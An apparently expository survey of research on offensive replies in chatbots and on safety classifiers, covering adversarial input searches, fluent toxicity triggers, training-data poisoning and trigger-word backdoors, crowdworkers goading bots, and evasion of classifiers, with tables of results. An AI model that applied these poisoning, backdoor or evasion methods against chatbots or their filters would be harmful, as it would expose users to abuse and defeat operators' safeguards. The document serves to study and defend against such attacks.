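An attacker can search for a harmful input without starting from an ordinary message. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) asked whether any input would lead a well-trained model to give an aggressive or insulting reply. They trained models on Ubuntu technical support chats and Switchboard telephone conversations, which are mostly friendly, and on film subtitles from OpenSubtitles. They then wrote a list of 1,000 malicious replies, such as "shut up", and used a program to search for inputs that would make each one likely.

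Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, is needed to understand the results. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)])

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Perplexity is low for ordinary sentences and very high for nonsense.

He and Glass counted a "hit" in three ways. Under greedy decoding, the model had to produce the malicious reply itself. For sampling, the average test required the reply's words to be, on average, at least as predictable to the model as those in real replies typically were. The stricter every-word test required every word to reach that typical level. They ran both sampling tests twice, once with any input allowed and once with only inputs about as predictable as real messages. The table gives the share of malicious replies that the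 search could hit for one of their two model designs.

| Training data | Greedy, any input | Average test, any input | Average test, realistic input | Every-word test, any input | Every-word test, realistic input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 57.7% | 49.2% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 60.8% | 29.4% | 9.8% |

Limiting the search to realistic inputs made little difference to results on the average test, but it removed two thirds of the OpenSubtitles hits on the every-word test. The standard for realism was loose, since some of the Switchboard inputs that passed were stammering repetitions of common words.

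With greedy decoding, the models trained on friendly conversation never produced a malicious reply. The search method was probably good enough to find inputs that worked, because when He and Glass tested it on 500 ordinary replies that the Ubuntu model was known to produce, it found an input for 83% of them. But greedy decoding also made the conversation very dull, with many variations on "I don't know".

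The high hit rates for sampling show that, under the model, malicious replies were often about as likely as typical real replies of the same length. They do not show how often a user would see one, because any particular reply is very unlikely. The Ubuntu model's perplexity on real replies was about 51, so a three-word insult passes the average test if its probability, counting the marker that ends the reply, is at least 1/51⁴, or about one in 7 million.

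Of the Ubuntu replies that passed the every-word test with realistic inputs, more than 70% did not appear in the training data. The model had put them together from harmless parts. Ubuntu users often talk about killing processes and sometimes joke that someone will kill them, so the model treated "I will kill you" as a reasonable sentence. He and Glass attribute this to training that gave the model examples of what to say but none of what to avoid.

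### Negative training and its cost

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) propose a method for making malicious replies less likely. A program first searches for an input that is likely to produce a malicious reply. Training then lowers the probability of that reply to that input, while some ordinary training on real conversations continues so that the model can still converse normally. The cycle repeats with a new search each time.

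They trained against 500 malicious replies and tested on 500 others. In another experiment, they added 2,000 automatic paraphrases to the training list. The table gives hit rates on the unseen replies with realistic inputs, using the average test for Switchboard and the every-word test for the other two datasets.

| Training data | Before | After 500 replies | After 2,500 replies | Perplexity before | Perplexity after 2,500 |
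|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 5.2% | 1.4% | 0% | 59.5 | 63.4 |
| Switchboard | 21% | 9.4% | 1.6% | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| OpenSubtitles | 13.6% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 70.8 | 75.9 |

The method worked well on replies it had not trained against, but these often closely resembled the training examples, so they were an easier test than a new kind of insult would be. For instance, "You are really bad" was in the test list and "you are bad" was in the training list.

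The training made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation, raising perplexity on real replies by 1 to 7%. It also lowered the probability of words like "you" and "are", even in normal sentences, because they appear in many insults. He and Glass had to exempt the most common words from the penalty.

### Fluent attacks

Earlier automatic attacks on language models often used strings of nonsense. Developers can block these by rejecting messages with very high perplexity, and they wouldn't work on voice assistants, which are built for ordinary speech. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, therefore looked for attacks that read like part of the conversation.

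Two copies of DialoGPT talked to each other for 10 turns, with one copy attacking on the third turn. The three attacks were nonsense triggers, a version optimised for fluency, and one that also took the conversation into account. Each attack was tested in 100 conversations, half starting from neutral encyclopedia topics and half from Reddit posts on more sensitive subjects.

| Message | Average perplexity |
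|---|---|
| Nonsense trigger | about 10 million |
| Trigger optimised for fluency | about 10,000 |
| Attack that fits the conversation | about 160 |
| No attack | about 39 |

Human judges found that all three attacks drew a toxic reply about 20% of the time, so making an attack fluent did not make it less effective. With 100 conversations, the true rate could be from about 13% to 29%. DialoGPT sometimes replied offensively even to polite small talk, so some of the toxic replies would have come without an attack.

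A perplexity of 160 is still four times that of unattacked conversation. But DialoGPT generated those unattacked conversations, and real people are probably less predictable, so a filter strict enough to stop the fluent attack would likely block many ordinary users.

Mehrabi and colleagues call these attacks "imperceptible", meaning that the messages are fluent. The most effective version selected the most toxic message available, and a version that selected the least toxic one worked worst. A classifier that reads the user's message could therefore catch many of these attacks, although it would also flag users who are only angry or quoting someone.

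People can also write these inputs by hand, as crowdworkers did for an earlier dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. When Mehrabi and colleagues tried it themselves, they got a toxic reply in 10% of cases.

### Masking the words that cause the reply

A simple defence is to check each reply and, if it is toxic, replace it with an offer to talk about something else. This is very safe if the classifier is good, but it derails the conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues tried to keep the conversation going:

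1. The system writes a reply, and a toxicity classifier checks it.
2. If the reply is toxic, an interpretability tool finds the word in it that contributed most to that judgement.
3. A second tool finds the word in the user's message that did most to produce the offending word.
4. The system hides that word from the generator and writes a new reply.
5. The classifier checks the new reply. If it is still toxic, the system hides more words and tries again.

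Masking and changing the subject each removed every toxic reply, according to the defence's own classifier. Hiding one word was nearly always enough, and hiding three always was. But the perfect score means little, because the loop continues until that classifier accepts the reply. A test with GPT-2 on 100,000 text prompts gives a better idea of the real effect. One round of masking cut toxic outputs by 81% according to the defence's classifier, 31% according to Perspective API, and 23% according to a safety classifier built for dialogue. Against the researchers' handwritten attacks on DialoGPT, one round cut toxic replies by 70%.

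Human judges rated the masked replies higher for fluency and relevance than the changes of subject, which scored poorly on relevance. This comparison used only 27 conversations for each defence.

The method depends on finding a specific word responsible for the offense. Mehrabi and colleagues note that it may fail in subtler cases. Replying "I think so" to a racist claim would be one such case. Hiding the worst word in a user's hateful message could also prevent the system from objecting to the message, and a polite reply to the rest may be no better than changing the subject.

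### Attacks through the training data

All these attacks leave the model unchanged. If a company keeps training a chatbot on its conversations with users, an attacker can change how it replies to everyone, as some of Tay's users tried to do. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such training attacks work.

They attacked a small BlenderBot and DD-BART, a chatbot they made by fine-tuning a language model on everyday conversations. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, because exposing real people to the attack would have been unethical. Automated malicious users added toxic remarks to some of the conversations, and the researchers then fine-tuned each chatbot on the resulting conversations. The table gives the share of toxic replies under the most effective of three versions of the attack.

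| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, clean messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, clean messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 43.2% |

The 1% row is the most worrying for a large service, because few attackers could control a third of its conversations. At 1%, the chatbots still behaved well with polite users but had begun to reply abusively to abusive ones. The true rates are higher than those shown, because the classifier that counted toxic replies caught only about two thirds of toxic messages in its own test.

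Weeks and colleagues also tried to plant a *backdoor*, which makes a chatbot offensive only when a particular word appears. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of messages containing the word and 1.3% of clean messages without it. This version of the attack was less effective on BlenderBot, with a rate of only 2% even when 30% of conversations were poisoned. The rate rose to over 99% when the attackers used more repetitive toxic remarks, but repetition also makes an attack easier to detect.

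Filtering the training data worked well until the attackers adapted. With 30% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 60.5% of toxic messages without the filter and 5.9% with it. When the attackers reworded their remarks to get past toxicity classifiers, the rate with the filter was 36.7%. A second filter on the chatbot's replies lowered this to 18.2%. The researchers did not test whether a company could catch the attack by spotting the fake accounts.

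A related risk arises when a company fine-tunes a model on conversations from a source it cannot fully trust. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Optimus* with models including LLaMA-2-Chat, a 2023 assistant that Meta had trained to be safe. They fine-tuned it on data in which 30% of the replies were offensive, then measured its toxic replies to toxic messages. They repeated the experiment with data in which 10% of the replies were harmful in context, such as agreement with toxic remarks.

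| Training data for LLaMA-2-Chat | Offensive replies | Replies harmful in context |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Poisoned, flagged examples deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Poisoned, flagged replies replaced with a stock reply | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Poisoned, flagged replies replaced with tailored replies | 7.1% | 7.6% |

Replacing bad replies worked much better than deleting them. The clean conversations contained no hostile messages, so after deletion, the model probably learned how to answer such messages mainly from toxic replies that the classifier had missed. Replacement gave it thousands of better examples.

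The table uses the researchers' best classifier. With OpenAI's moderation tool instead, tailored replacements still left 27.5% of replies offensive. Cheruvu and colleagues then added a training step that raises the probability of each replacement relative to the toxic reply it replaced. This cut the figure to 15.4%, still above the 8.8% for clean data. In every other combination of classifier and replacement they tried, the extra step brought LLaMA-2-Chat below its clean-data rate.

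## Detecting offensive language in a conversation

Masking, filtering and replacing replies all depend on a classifier that can tell an offensive message from a harmless one. Early classifiers mostly learned from single comments whose writers were not trying to avoid detection. A user can get an insult past such a classifier by using wording it has not learned. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) developed a training method to counter such evasion.

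### Training against people who try to fool the classifier

The method has four steps:

1. Build it: train a classifier to label messages safe or offensive.
2. Break it: ask crowdworkers to write messages that they consider offensive but the classifier labels safe.
3. Fix it: train a new classifier on these messages together with the earlier data.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the new classifier.

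The first classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Dinan and colleagues fine-tuned it on comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. About 10% of the comments were offensive. The classifier reached an F1 of 83% on comments it had not seen. A simpler classifier, fastText, which averages numerical representations of the words in a comment, reached 71%.

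Dinan and colleagues told workers to treat a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They chose this wording to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own definition. This standard is much broader than hate speech, since even a mild put-down counts.

Workers earned a point each time they fooled the classifier, up to five points, and had two tries at each point. After every try, they saw how the classifier had labeled their message, so they could learn its weaknesses. For half of the messages, they also received a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

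Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 offensive messages. For comparison, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to beat a classifier. They mixed each set with nine times as many safe messages, taken from friendly conversations between strangers getting to know each other.

People wrote differently when they were trying to avoid detection. The table shows what annotators found in 100 ordinary messages and 100 from the first adversarial round.

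| Feature | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other insulting words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Requires knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

The samples are small, so the difference in sarcasm is only three messages, but word counts over all the messages confirm the main trend. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of ordinary messages and 1.2% of third-round messages, while the word "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary messages and 9.8% of third-round messages. One adversarial message used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. Others suggested eating cats, which is offensive only to a reader who knows that many cultures find it unacceptable.

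The classifiers became harder to fool. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The next table gives F1 scores on messages held back for testing.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Trained on 3,000 ordinary messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
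| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The zeros result from how the data was collected. The second round, for example, kept only offensive messages that both the original classifier and the round 1 classifier had labelled safe. Neither classifier detected any of them, so recall and F1 are both zero. Similarly, the round 2 classifier scores 0 on the third round because workers had targeted it. The older round 1 classifier scores 32.1 on that round, but this does not show that it was better.

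The fair comparison is between the final classifier and the one trained on the same number of ordinary messages, because workers had attacked neither. The final classifier caught 65% of the adversarial messages, and the other caught about 29%. Collecting messages from people who were trying to avoid detection therefore helped much more than collecting the same number of plain insults.

Still, 67.6 probably overestimates how well the final classifier would do against a new attacker. The score comes from messages written to fool earlier classifiers, and someone who could test messages on the final one would look for its particular weaknesses.

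The fall from 83.3 to 78.0 on Wikipedia comments came entirely from false alarms. Recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision dropped from 85% to 71%. This may be because the new training data paired offensive messages made of ordinary words with safe messages that were all friendly small talk. A classifier trained this way may wrongly flag blunt arguments between editors.

The choice of measure also affects how well a classifier appears to perform. Many papers of the time reported weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for safe and offensive messages according to how common each is. The original classifier had a weighted F1 of 84.6% on the adversarial messages, although it caught none of the offensive ones.

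### What the rest of the conversation adds

In a further round, workers read part of a friendly conversation and had to write an offensive next reply that both the original classifier and the round 3 classifier would label safe. In one conversation, a speaker said they cooked occasionally but preferred reading, and a worker answered that reading the menu didn't count.

Workers averaged 2.89 points, up from 1.6, even though they faced a stronger classifier. They could use the conversation to imply something offensive without saying it outright, and their messages became shorter. The size of the increase is uncertain because Dinan and colleagues also report that 77% of attempts succeeded, which would normally mean a score well above 2.89.

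They then trained three kinds of classifier on 3,000 of these replies and 27,000 safe ones. The scores are F1 averaged over five training runs.

| Classifier | Reply alone | Reply and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, with the reply marked off from the conversation | 59.0 | 66.4 |

Adding the conversation to the input made fastText worse at detecting offensive replies, probably because it averages all the words together, so a short reply has little effect on the result. BERT improved, most of all when its input marked which words belonged to the reply.

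The classifier's score of 59.0 without the conversation is surprisingly high for replies that were supposed to depend on it. After training on similar replies, the classifier may have been able to recognise many of them as rude on their own. The safe replies also came from people having a pleasant chat, so it may have learned the crowdworkers' style as well as their insults. Sun and colleagues' later DiaSafety dataset is a better test of context because it left out replies that were unsafe on their own.

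### Why most flags can be wrong

All of these test sets contained about 10% offensive messages. In real use the share, or base rate, may be far lower, and precision falls with it. If r is the classifier's recall, f is the share of safe messages that it wrongly flags, and b is the base rate, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table shows the results for 100,000 messages checked by a hypothetical classifier that has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of safe messages.

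| Share offensive | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

When fewer messages are offensive, a classifier makes fewer correct flags but almost as many false alarms, so its precision falls. The round 3 classifier from *Build it Break it Fix it* had a precision of about 70% on the adversarial test. If only one message in a thousand were offensive, its precision would be about 2% with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

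A base rate of 0.1% for offensive replies is realistic for an assistant. Detoxify flagged 0.09% of the Grok replies that Migliarini and colleagues collected, although the true rate was probably higher. Abuse from users is much more common, making up an estimated 5 to 30% of what they write to conversational systems. The same classifier could therefore be useful on users' messages but wrong about nearly every assistant reply it flags.

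Current classifiers also raise false alarms at this level. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's classifier had false-alarm rates of 3%, 6% and 0.1% on three sets of ordinary questions about images and documents, which NVIDIA assumed were all harmless. If a system replaces every flagged reply and errors are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate means that nearly two thirds of harmless conversations with 20 replies will lose at least one of them.

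To reach even 50% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, the example classifier would have to reduce its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08%. Another option is to require flags from two classifiers. Each flag multiplies the odds that a message is offensive by 16, the ratio of the classifier's 80% recall to its 5% false-alarm rate. Two independent flags would raise the odds from 1:999 to 256:999, which is a precision of 20%. Recall would fall to 64%, because both classifiers must catch the message. The gain in precision would be smaller in practice, because real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models describes a similar arrangement inside the company, where small, fast classifiers select the content that a slower model assesses, mainly to save time and computing power.

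### How labels limit a detector

Annotators' errors limit both how good a classifier can become and how well it can score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are truly offensive and annotators mislabel 2% of each kind. They will label 2 offensive messages as safe and 18 safe ones as offensive. Measured against these labels, a perfect classifier would have a precision of 98% but a recall of only 84%, because it did not flag those 18, and an F1 of 91%.

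Real disagreement is often much greater than this, as it was among the annotators of ToxiChat. In *Build it Break it Fix it*, the worker who wrote a message also decided that it was offensive, while two other workers had to approve each safe message.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it reflects different standards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by the Qwen Team, the Alibaba group that builds the Qwen models, shows how much this can affect scores. Its classifier, Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on who is judging. To create training examples for this label, the team trained some models that tended to flag messages and others that tended to let them pass, then labelled the messages on which these models disagreed as controversial.

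Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which counts controversial messages as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On a test called Aegis, the largest version had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On an older OpenAI test, the same classifier had an F1 of 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The results differed because the people who labelled the two tests used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

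The Qwen Team's headline result is an average F1 of 90.0% on seven English tests of users' messages, but this takes the better mode for each test. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of an existing classifier, PolyGuard. A company can choose the mode that suits its standards, but it can't switch modes for each message after seeing the right answer.

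Labels can also be consistently biased. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined datasets of tweets used to train classifiers. Annotators had more often marked tweets as toxic when they contained features of African American English, a group of dialects spoken by many Black Americans. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to mark a tweet offensive when told its dialect, so part of the problem was that they had misread ordinary speech.

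More data of the same kind would not solve this. Random errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but if annotators always misjudge one dialect in the same direction, the classifier learns that mistake more reliably from a larger dataset. Comparing the classifier with labels from similar annotators would not reveal the problem either, because its false alarms would count as correct.

Words for identities cause false alarms for a related reason. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in a Wikipedia dataset but only 0.5% of comments overall. A comment containing the word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. Even if every label were right, a classifier would learn to associate the word with toxicity and might flag someone who merely mentions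 being gay. Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding harmless text containing such words to the training data, so that the classifier had to use the rest of the sentence.

Profanity filters have long made the mistake of reacting to isolated words. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall that in 1996 residents of Scunthorpe, England, could not sign up for the internet service AOL because its filter matched a four-letter profanity inside the town's name. Classifiers are now far better, but *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, still lists its sensitivity to harmless trigger words as something to improve.

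### The DSTC12 multilingual task

Annotators' standards vary even more between countries. The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), part of a series of research competitions, tested this. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which teams built classifiers to judge whether a chatbot's reply was safe, using only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

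A reply counted as unsafe if it fell into one of seven categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, or hate. This definition is narrower than the one in *Build it Break it Fix it*, because a personal insult may not fit any of them.

The development data combined three existing English datasets, with about 213,000 utterances for training. The first was the set of replies in context from *Build it Break it Fix it*. The second, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, came from people goading chatbots. The third, ProsocialDialog, contained constructive replies to problematic messages. The organisers used a language model to translate all the data into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

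The test had two parts. The multilingual part used 325 examples from machine-written conversations and 227 in which a harmful request relied on earlier turns for its meaning, translated into the same languages. Human checkers found that some translations by GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, had changed whether a reply was safe, so the organisers translated the English examples again with the larger GPT-4o. The cultural part had 437 examples based on laws and customs in 50 countries. GPT-4o judged whether each reply broke the relevant rule, and one graduate student checked the labels.

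The organisers scored classifiers by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen unsafe reply a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Only two teams entered, and the organisers compared their classifiers with the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Classifier | Multilingual part | Cultural part |
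|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 0.965 | 0.483 |
| Team 2 | 0.852 | 0.483 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.810 | 0.513 |

Team 3 did very well on translated examples. It gave the organisers no description, but it seems to have fine-tuned language models on the development data. On the cultural part, all three classifiers did about as well as guessing. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the teams' models lose cultural knowledge, since Llama Guard scored slightly higher. But with 437 examples, chance can easily move a score by 0.05, so the difference of 0.03 is weak evidence for this.

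The failure is hard to see in the official ranking because the average gave the cultural part only as much weight as a single language, and Team 3's overall score was 0.905. ROC-AUC also does not depend on the base rate, so even 0.965 on the multilingual part does not show what share of flags would be correct in use. The cultural results show that translating a safety dataset into many languages does not teach a classifier what is acceptable where those languages are spoken.

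### Classifiers that read a written policy

One way to deal with different standards is to tell the classifier which one to apply. Many of the open-weight safety classifiers released in 2025 and 2026 allow this. Anyone can download and run these models.

Older classifiers learn fixed categories in training, so changing what counts as offensive requires new labels and retraining. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the rules in plain language along with the text to classify. With different rules, the same model could serve a comedy app that permits insults between friends but bans jokes about race, and a children's game that bans both.

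OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, checks text against a written policy. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, the model reasons about whether the text breaks it, and the output ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A developer can read the reasoning to see why the model flagged something, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

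Other developers have built smaller versions. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, from June 2026, has 4 billion parameters and accepts a list of allowed and disallowed behaviours. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks how to lower cholesterol with supplements. The default policy would flag the question, but the model labels it safe when the written policy allows general health advice. The classifier in *SingGuard* (2026) comes with default rules that an operator can narrow, extend or replace.

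Two models released in October 2026 each answer several policy questions at once. PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, has only 1.7 billion parameters and scores each category from 0 to 1. Ponak and colleagues say it is fast enough for live chat. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces a similar model that needs roughly the same amount of computation as the number of questions grows, apart from the extra needed to read a longer policy.

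These models are convenient when a company has too few examples to train its own classifier, but they are not necessarily more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. On ToxicChat, a test made of messages users sent to a chatbot, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of about 80%, slightly below that of OpenAI's general model GPT-5.

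On a harder internal test, a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. Training the model to follow policies helped, but it still got at least one label wrong on more than half of the texts.

Longer reasoning does not always help either. NVIDIA tested its model on policies for particular businesses, with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it for a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73.

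### Weaknesses in long conversations

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could list exactly which rules of a policy a conversation broke. It used 1,000 conversations averaging about 13 turns, each with a policy at three levels of difficulty. The simplest policies averaged 16 rules that the model could check separately. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote everything in terms of invented concepts. The topics included discrimination and defamation, but also fraud, privacy and academic cheating.

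| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.5, a general OpenAI model from before GPT-6, was one of the two best performers. Its score of 54.0% is better than it looks, because a mistake on any of the 16 rules makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time would get the whole answer right about half the time.

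gpt-oss-safeguard's drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is more serious, because real policies contain many exceptions. Checking one rule at a time restored most of its performance, but the testers had already gathered the exceptions and conditions relevant to each rule. A company would have to gather these itself and run the model dozens of times per conversation.

Many of the errors resembled those crowdworkers had seen in 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched a keyword in the conversation regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker had denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as endorsed by the chatbot when the chatbot had quoted or rejected it. In a conversation about prejudice, a model making this kind of error would flag the reply that objects to a slur.

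One weakness of the benchmark is that language models wrote the conversations and policies and also voted on the correct labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled, but even an error rate of a few per cent per rule would make exact lists much harder to match.

Classifiers with fixed categories also differ greatly on longer conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared several on human-written conversations. Qwen3Guard had a ROC-AUC of 0.997, while the small Llama Guard 3 used as the DSTC12 baseline had 0.695. A company that relied on the smaller classifier would miss many harmful conversations or flag many harmless ones.

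### Weaknesses across languages

Some classifiers that detect toxic messages very well in English do very poorly in some other languages. The Qwen Team tested classifiers on toxic messages in about 40 languages. WildGuard, an open classifier from 2024, had an F1 of 93.9% in English but 17.3% in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, had an F1 of 92.1% in English and 88.4% in Arabic, and averaged 83.9% over the 30 languages with less training data.

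Qwen3Guard's training data included machine translations into 15 languages, and its developers say it supports 119. *CREST* (2025) describes an approach that requires fewer resources. Its developers divided 100 languages into groups of related ones and trained a classifier on just 13, so that what it learned in one language would carry over to others in the same group.

A test in African languages suggests caution about such claims. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from difficult questions written by 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers and religious leaders. GPT-5 wrote a policy for each question. Other models wrote short conversations that followed or broke the policy, and Google Translate translated the results into 10 languages. The table gives F1 scores for detecting replies that broke the policy.

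| Classifier | All in English | African language, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-3.1, a general model | 98 | 83 | 81 |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard have fixed categories, so their low English scores partly reflect rules that their developers never trained them to enforce. Every classifier in the table scores lower on African languages than on English, which is the more useful result. Machine translation probably accounts for some of this drop. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded poor translations, but native speakers checked samples in only four languages.

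gpt-oss-safeguard performed worse when the policy was translated as well as the conversation, and the larger model was affected more. A company that uses it to moderate Yoruba or Zulu conversations would therefore probably do better to leave the policy in English. DynaGuard showed the opposite pattern, so this has to be tested for each model. Results also varied by language. When the policy and conversation were both in Swahili, the average error rate of a selection of models was 24%, compared with 44% when both were in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

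## Training and filtering the reply generator

Developers can use a safety classifier to clean up or rewrite a chatbot's training conversations before release, or to check each reply before the user sees it. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) compared these approaches on one chatbot, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, a longer version of the same study, covers more methods.

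### Goading chatbots on purpose

In *Build it Break it Fix it*, crowdworkers wrote messages to fool a classifier. Xu and colleagues wanted examples of attacks on chatbots, so they asked workers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had 14 messages, starting with the worker's. After every reply, the worker guessed what share of people would consider it unsafe. At least three other workers later judged each message.

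The dataset contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. Workers got at least one offensive reply in 79% of the conversations.

Practice made workers better at getting unsafe replies from the bot. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 4% with each task a worker had completed, and by about 15% with each further message in a conversation. At that rate, the odds at the end of a conversation were about five times those at the start. The researchers think workers were discovering the particular bot's weak points. Some workers also had a talent for it, since those who went on to complete many tasks did better than others even on their first.

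Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers easily catch. New instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead. Workers then wrote fewer offensive messages but got more unsafe replies. The odds of an unsafe reply doubled by the workers' own judgement, but rose by only about 21% according to the people who checked the messages later. The checkers may be more reliable because they were not trying to elicit unsafe replies, although the researchers gave extra weight to the workers, who had followed the conversation more closely.

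Bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of safe ones. The offensive messages relied more on hate speech and veiled insults than on swearing.

### A classifier trained on the attacks

Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on these conversations together with the older datasets. It reached an F1 of 80.8 on conversations held back for testing. Three similar classifiers trained only on other data scored about 61, and the 2019 classifier that reads the whole conversation scored 48.3.

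The new classifier had an advantage because it was the only one trained on attacks of this kind. It still did about as well as the others on the older tests, so training on attacks did little harm to its performance there. A version that read only the latest message scored 78.3, 2.5 points lower than the full version, so most of the improvement came from training on attacks rather than from reading the earlier messages.

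### Deleting bad examples or rewriting them

The simplest way to use a classifier in training is to filter the data. Each training example is a conversation and a person's reply to it, and developers delete the example if the classifier flags either part. They have to filter the pretraining data, because a model that learned offensive language there can still use it after fine-tuning on polite conversations.

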